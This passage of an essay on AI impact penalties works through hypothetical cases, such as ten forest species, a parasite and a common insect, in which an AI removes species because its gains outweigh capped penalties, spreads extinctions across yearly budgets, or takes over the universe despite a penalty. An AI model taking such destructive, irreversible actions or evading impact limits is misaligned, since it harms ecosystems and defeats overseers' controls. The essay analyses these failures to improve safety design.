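In the earlier wetland example, emptying the wetland earned 6 points more than a reversible treatment and had 2/3 of a unit more impact. The AI therefore empties the wetland if β is below 9 and treats the animals if β is above 9.

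### A penalty with a ceiling

Relative reachability averages losses that are each at most 1, so it is also at most 1. If the penalty applies once, an AI therefore loses at most β by destroying something. The suffering the AI can prevent has no such limit, because it grows with the number of animals.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each animal's death prevents 1 unit of future suffering, and that a pond has 1,000 frogs while a forest has 10 billion insects. Killing all the frogs gains 1,000 units and killing all the insects gains 10 billion, but the penalty for either is at most β. A β of 2,000 could protect the pond but not the forest, which would need a β of more than 10 billion. With a β that high, an AI could give the frogs a treatment worth 1,000 units only if the treatment's measured impact was less than one ten-millionth.

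A fully reversible treatment would still be possible, because its undiscounted penalty is zero whatever the weight. This is the best argument for an enormous β, which would prevent irreversible changes but still let the AI vaccinate. But few treatments are certain to be reversible. If a vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out a beetle, and losing the beetle has an impact of 0.5, the expected penalty is 5,000 units, five times what the vaccine gains. An enormous β also would not stop an AI from reducing every species to a few breeding animals, like the herd of 20 deer in the earlier example, because that penalty is zero too.

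The choice of baseline affects how high β has to be. With a stepwise inaction baseline, the AI is penalized once for emptying a forest but receives the reward at every later step. If the discount factor is 0.99, preventing 1 unit of suffering per step is worth 100 units in total, so β has to be at least 100. With a factor of 0.999, it has to be at least 1,000. A starting-state baseline doesn't have this problem, because the penalty continues for as long as the reward does.

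Attainable utility preservation (AUP) has a similar ceiling on losses, and Turner and colleagues found clear evidence of it in their gridworlds. When the goal was worth 1 point and the penalty weight λ was above 1, the agent never finished its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and any chance of auxiliary reward, so the scaled penalty was 1 and reaching the goal was worth 1 − λ. When λ was very small, the agent began pushing the crate into the corner again. Their standard setting for λ was 0.67.

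Nothing was destroyed when the episode ended, but the calculation would be the same for an AI that destroyed everything its auxiliary rewards depended on. The penalty for a total loss is λ, and any larger reward outweighs it. If the goal had been worth 100 points, λ would have had to exceed 100 to stop the agent. Turner and colleagues prove that if the designer multiplies the reward by a positive number, λ must be multiplied by the same number to keep the agent's behaviour the same, so a weight is high or low only in relation to a particular reward.

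"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" suggests that λ, the penalty's weight, loosely expresses how wrong the designer thinks the reward might be. This doesn't help much here, because a designer who realized that the reward favoured killing every animal in a forest would presumably rewrite it, while one who hadn't realized would choose a weight suited to smaller mistakes.

### Ten species

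Relative reachability has another problem when the AI gains from each extinction. The example below is invented, but its results follow from the definition.

Take the earlier case of ten species, in which extinction is permanent and all 1,024 combinations count equally, and suppose that they share a forest and that one of them is a parasite. Each loss halves the number of combinations the AI can still reach, so losing k species has an impact of 1 − 2^(−k). If removing each species prevents 1 unit of suffering, then

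AI's total = k − β × (1 − 2^(−k))

| Species removed | Impact | Total if β = 12 | Total if β = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −5.0 | −3.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −7.0 | −4.8 |
| 5 | 0.969 | −6.6 | −3.7 |
| 9 | 0.998 | −3.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | −2.0 | 1.0 |

With a penalty weight β of 12 the AI does nothing, and with a β of 9 it removes all ten species. The switch happens at about 10.01. No value of β makes it remove only the parasite, because each extinction adds half as much penalty as the one before but the same gain, so if the first is worth doing, all the others are too.

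The protection is also fragile. Suppose β is 12 and one species dies out for reasons unrelated to the AI. Removing the other nine now adds only 0.499 to the impact, which raises the penalty by about 6 points, while the AI gains 9 points on its objective. An AI that had left ten species alone would therefore eliminate the remaining nine, unless the designer recalculated the penalty using only the combinations that were still possible.

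Changing most of the assumptions wouldn't lead the AI to choose the parasite-only plan. Even with 1,000 species, the first extinction would still incur half the penalty for losing all of them. Food webs wouldn't make much difference either. If some combinations were impossible because, say, a flower needed a particular bee, the penalties for individual extinctions would change, but losing a species would never add more to the total penalty after other losses than before them. Unequal gains could make a difference, but only if the parasite accounted for more than half of all the suffering the AI could prevent by emptying the forest.

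The result depends mainly on the AI's gains adding up while the penalty for each further loss shrinks. It also assumes that extinction is permanent, but dropping that assumption would weaken the penalty. If the AI could bring the species back at any time, the undiscounted penalty for removing them would be zero.

A designer could fix the shrinking penalty by counting how many times the number of reachable combinations has halved. Each extinction would then add the same amount to the penalty, which would no longer be capped at 1.

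### The same price for every species

AUP can also penalize the loss of each species equally. Suppose the designer replaces relative reachability with ten auxiliary rewards, each of which gives a point per step while a different species exists. Ignoring small effects of timing, removing one species eliminates a tenth of the auxiliary reward the AI could earn, so the penalty is β/10. This assumes that the AI removes all its chosen species in a single action. If it removed them one at a time with a stepwise baseline, the scaling term would shrink after each loss, and the penalty per species would rise from β/10 to β/9, β/8 and so on. The total penalty for removing all ten would be about 2.9β instead of β, so the AI would have a reason to remove them all at once.

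If every removal gained 1 unit, the AI would still remove everything if β were below 10 and nothing if it were above 10. But suppose the parasite causes far more suffering than the other species, so that removing it gains 3 units and removing any other species gains 0.5. The AI then removes the parasite if β is below 30 and the others only if β is below 5. A β between 5 and 30 therefore makes it remove only the parasite, which many designers would want.

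Now suppose one of the other nine species is a very common insect, and the AI expects to gain 20 units by removing it.

| β | What the AI removes |
|---|---|
| Below 5 | All ten species |
| 5 to 30 | The parasite and the insect |
| 30 to 200 | Only the insect |
| Above 200 | Nothing |

No weight now gives the result the designers wanted. At weights between 30 and 200, the penalty preserves the parasite but not the insect, which is arguably worse than having no parasite control at all.

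This happens because the penalty is the same for every species, while the AI's gain depends on how many animals a species has and its estimate of how much they suffer. The result doesn't depend on there being ten species or on the exact gains. A forest may have millions of insects for every deer, so it is fairly mild to assume that the gain for one species is 40 times that for an ordinary one.

The designer could give the insect's auxiliary reward more weight. If the penalty for losing the insect were 2.5β instead of β/10, a β of 10 would again make the AI remove only the parasite. But the designer would have to know in advance which animals the AI would have the strongest incentive to remove. The AI might also revise its estimate of the chance that insects can suffer. If that estimate rose from 1 percent to 10 percent, the AI's expected gain from removing them would be ten times as large.

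### Capping the reward

Armstrong and Levinstein saw that a large gain could outweigh the penalty for a large impact. They wanted a reward with a maximum that the AI could easily get close to, and a penalty with no maximum. Past a certain point, more impact would then always make the AI worse off.

Relative reachability doesn't meet the second condition. Neither does Armstrong and Levinstein's own formula based on billions of features, because the difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1. With either measure, capping the reward helps only if β is large enough compared with the cap.

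In the ten-species forest with the common insect, suppose the AI is rewarded for only the first 3 units of suffering it prevents. Removing every species then earns no more reward than removing the parasite and incurs ten times the penalty, so the AI won't eliminate the ecosystem at any β above zero. But the cap doesn't make the AI choose the right species. Removing only the insect also earns 3 units and incurs the same penalty as removing only the parasite, so the AI has no reason to prefer the parasite. With a cap of 4 units, it would prefer the insect.

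The cap has to stop the reward from growing, and rescaling the reward to run from 0 to 1 doesn't do that. The AI could prevent 27 units of suffering in this forest, so dividing every gain by 27 would give a reward with a maximum of 1. By Turner and colleagues' rule, the AI would then behave exactly as before if β were also divided by 27.

A cap also limits how much good the AI does. Once it has prevented 3 units of suffering, it has no reason to vaccinate anything else.

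### An impact budget

A designer could give the AI an impact budget instead of subtracting a penalty. The AI would then choose the highest-scoring plan whose impact stays within a fixed limit. Donald Hobson argued for this in a comment on Turner's post. He imagined a plan with an impact of 10^50 and a utility of 10^1000, which would probably involve taking over the universe. A budget would rule out this plan, but a penalty with any reasonable weight would allow it. Turner replied that his analysis limits utility to between 0 and 1, and that there are good theoretical reasons not to use a budget.

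In the ten-species forest, a budget can limit the AI to one extinction, which no penalty weight could do if each removal gains 1 unit. Under relative reachability, one extinction has an impact of 0.5 and two have an impact of 0.75, so an AI with a budget of 0.6 can remove at most one species, however much it would gain from removing the rest. TurnTrout proves that any plan an AI would choose at some penalty weight is also one it would choose at some budget, but that the reverse isn't always true. Lindner and colleagues note that a penalty weight can be seen as implying a limit on impact, though no weight in this example implies a limit of 0.6.

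The AI will still use its budget to remove the species whose removal gains it the most. It would remove the parasite if that gains 3 units and every other removal gains 0.5, but it would remove the insect instead if that gains 20. It also has no reason to leave any of the budget unused, so it would drive a songbird to extinction for a tiny reduction in suffering if it had no better use for the budget.

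The budget also has to cover the AI's whole working life. If the AI got a new budget of 0.6 every year, it could remove one species in the first year and all nine others in the second, because losing those nine adds only 0.499. Several AIs with separate budgets could do the same. Armstrong and Levinstein recognize that a series of low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. They suggest making each AI indifferent to whether the others exist, but they call this a patch for one problem and don't claim it is the only one.

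### Putting safety first

A stricter approach puts safety ahead of reward, so that no amount of reward can make up for a loss of safety. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed algorithms that maximize one reward, then maximize a second only as far as this doesn't reduce the first. They prove that the algorithms converge on the right behaviour, and show how to use them to impose safety constraints on an agent.

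In an example from *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), an agent can go left or right. From one starting point, going left is safer, so the agent gives up a high reward on the right. From another, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the reward. An AI built like this could put avoiding extinctions first and reducing suffering second, so that it wouldn't accept an extinction even to spare trillions of insects from suffering.

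But two plans for a forest hardly ever have exactly the same risk. If vaccinating deer raised the chance of an extinction by one in a billion, the AI would refuse, however many deer were dying. If it could lower the risk by fencing out farmers or breeding endangered parasites, it would have to do that before considering any animal's suffering. The designer could tell the AI to ignore very small differences in risk, but would then have to decide how small, and the AI might take such risks thousands of times.

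Krakovna and colleagues generally prefer penalties, but they think constraints work well when the designer knows exactly what the AI must avoid. Ecosystem elimination may be such a case. A rule against reducing any wild population by more than a tenth would stop an AI from emptying a forest or cutting a herd of 2,000 deer to 20. It would probably protect wild populations better than a general penalty. But it would also forbid most parasite eradication and many contraceptive campaigns, and it wouldn't protect anything the designer forgot to mention.

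### Exempting the changes people want

Armstrong and Levinstein point out that designers usually know much more about the good they want from an AI than about all the harm it might do. They therefore suggest exempting the intended effect from the penalty.

In the ten-species forest, this would solve the problem of the insect. If losing the parasite carries no penalty, the designer can raise β and the AI will still remove the parasite. With a β of 250, the penalty for removing any other species is 25 units. That is more than the AI could gain from removing even the insect, so it removes only the parasite.

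Schimpf and Fluri's objection applies here, since nobody can list every drastic action that might become necessary. But a designer who wanted an AI to eradicate warble flies and treat rabies could probably list those two actions. The indirect effects would be harder to deal with. Without the flies there might be more deer, which would eat more saplings. Exempting the loss of the flies wouldn't exempt the loss of the saplings, so a high enough β could still stop the AI from acting.

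Armstrong and Levinstein also describe a way to get a large effect from two AIs that each expect to have almost none. In their example, people need to aim a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical one, and each is designed to consider only what happens if the other is switched off. In that case the laser would miss, so giving the correct coordinate has little impact. Both AIs give correct answers, and the laser hits the asteroid. Similarly, one AI could design a vaccine for foxes while another designed the bait to carry it. The method fails if the AIs can observe each other, so it suits a calculation much better than years of managing a forest.

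### Finding the weight by trial

Designers who can't calculate the right β might look for it by trial and error. Starting with a low β is dangerous because the AI's first action might eliminate the ecosystem. An experimenter can reset a gridworld after that happens, but in the real world the natural approach is to start with a β so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest for AUP.

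Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a designer might lower the penalty's weight a million times with no effect, then get dangerous behaviour on the next step. Lindner and colleagues agree that a fixed step size can always jump over the safe range. In the ten-species forest with relative reachability and equal gains, smaller steps wouldn't help because there is no safe range to find. The AI does nothing as β falls from 12 to 11, and at 10 it removes every species.

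According to TurnTrout, gradual lowering is safe only if catastrophes score much higher on the impact measure than the plans people would be happy with. Suppose the reward runs from 0 to 1, every catastrophe has at least ten times the impact of any reasonable plan, and the best reasonable plan earns at least 0.3 more than the worst. Then after the AI first chooses a satisfactory plan, β would have to fall to a third of its value before a catastrophe could become the best choice. The designer needs to know only these few numbers, not every possible plan.

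That result is encouraging, but wildlife may not meet its conditions. Under relative reachability, losing all ten species has less than twice the impact of losing the parasite. With a separate auxiliary reward for each species, the ratio is 10. In the example without the insect, β could fall from 30 to 5 before the AI removed anything but the parasite. But if losing the insect would itself be a catastrophe, the ratio is only 1, because that loss has the same measured impact as losing the parasite.

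Even when a safe range exists, the first setting has to be on the safe side of it. TurnTrout suggests starting with an allowance about equal to the impact of making one paperclip and raising it by the same amount each time.

Armstrong and Levinstein have the more basic worry that a safe range may not exist for any useful task. If people notice that the AI has done anything at all, they may report and discuss it, as they certainly would if it cured a famous herd of elephants. That attention could affect economic policy or the future development of AI, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

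A designer could do most of the search for a penalty weight in simulations. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing an AI in a series of increasingly realistic environments. They compare this to running a trading program on past market data and then giving it extreme inputs. Simulation is much safer than experimenting on a forest, but a weight that works in a simulated pond may be far too low for a place with millions of times as many animals. The tests would have to include rewards as large as any the AI might later expect, including if it changed its mind about insects.

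Overman and Bayati raise the penalty's weight after each harm and lower it when there is none, rather than fixing it in advance. This requires someone to observe the harm first, which is too late if the harm is the permanent loss of an ecosystem.
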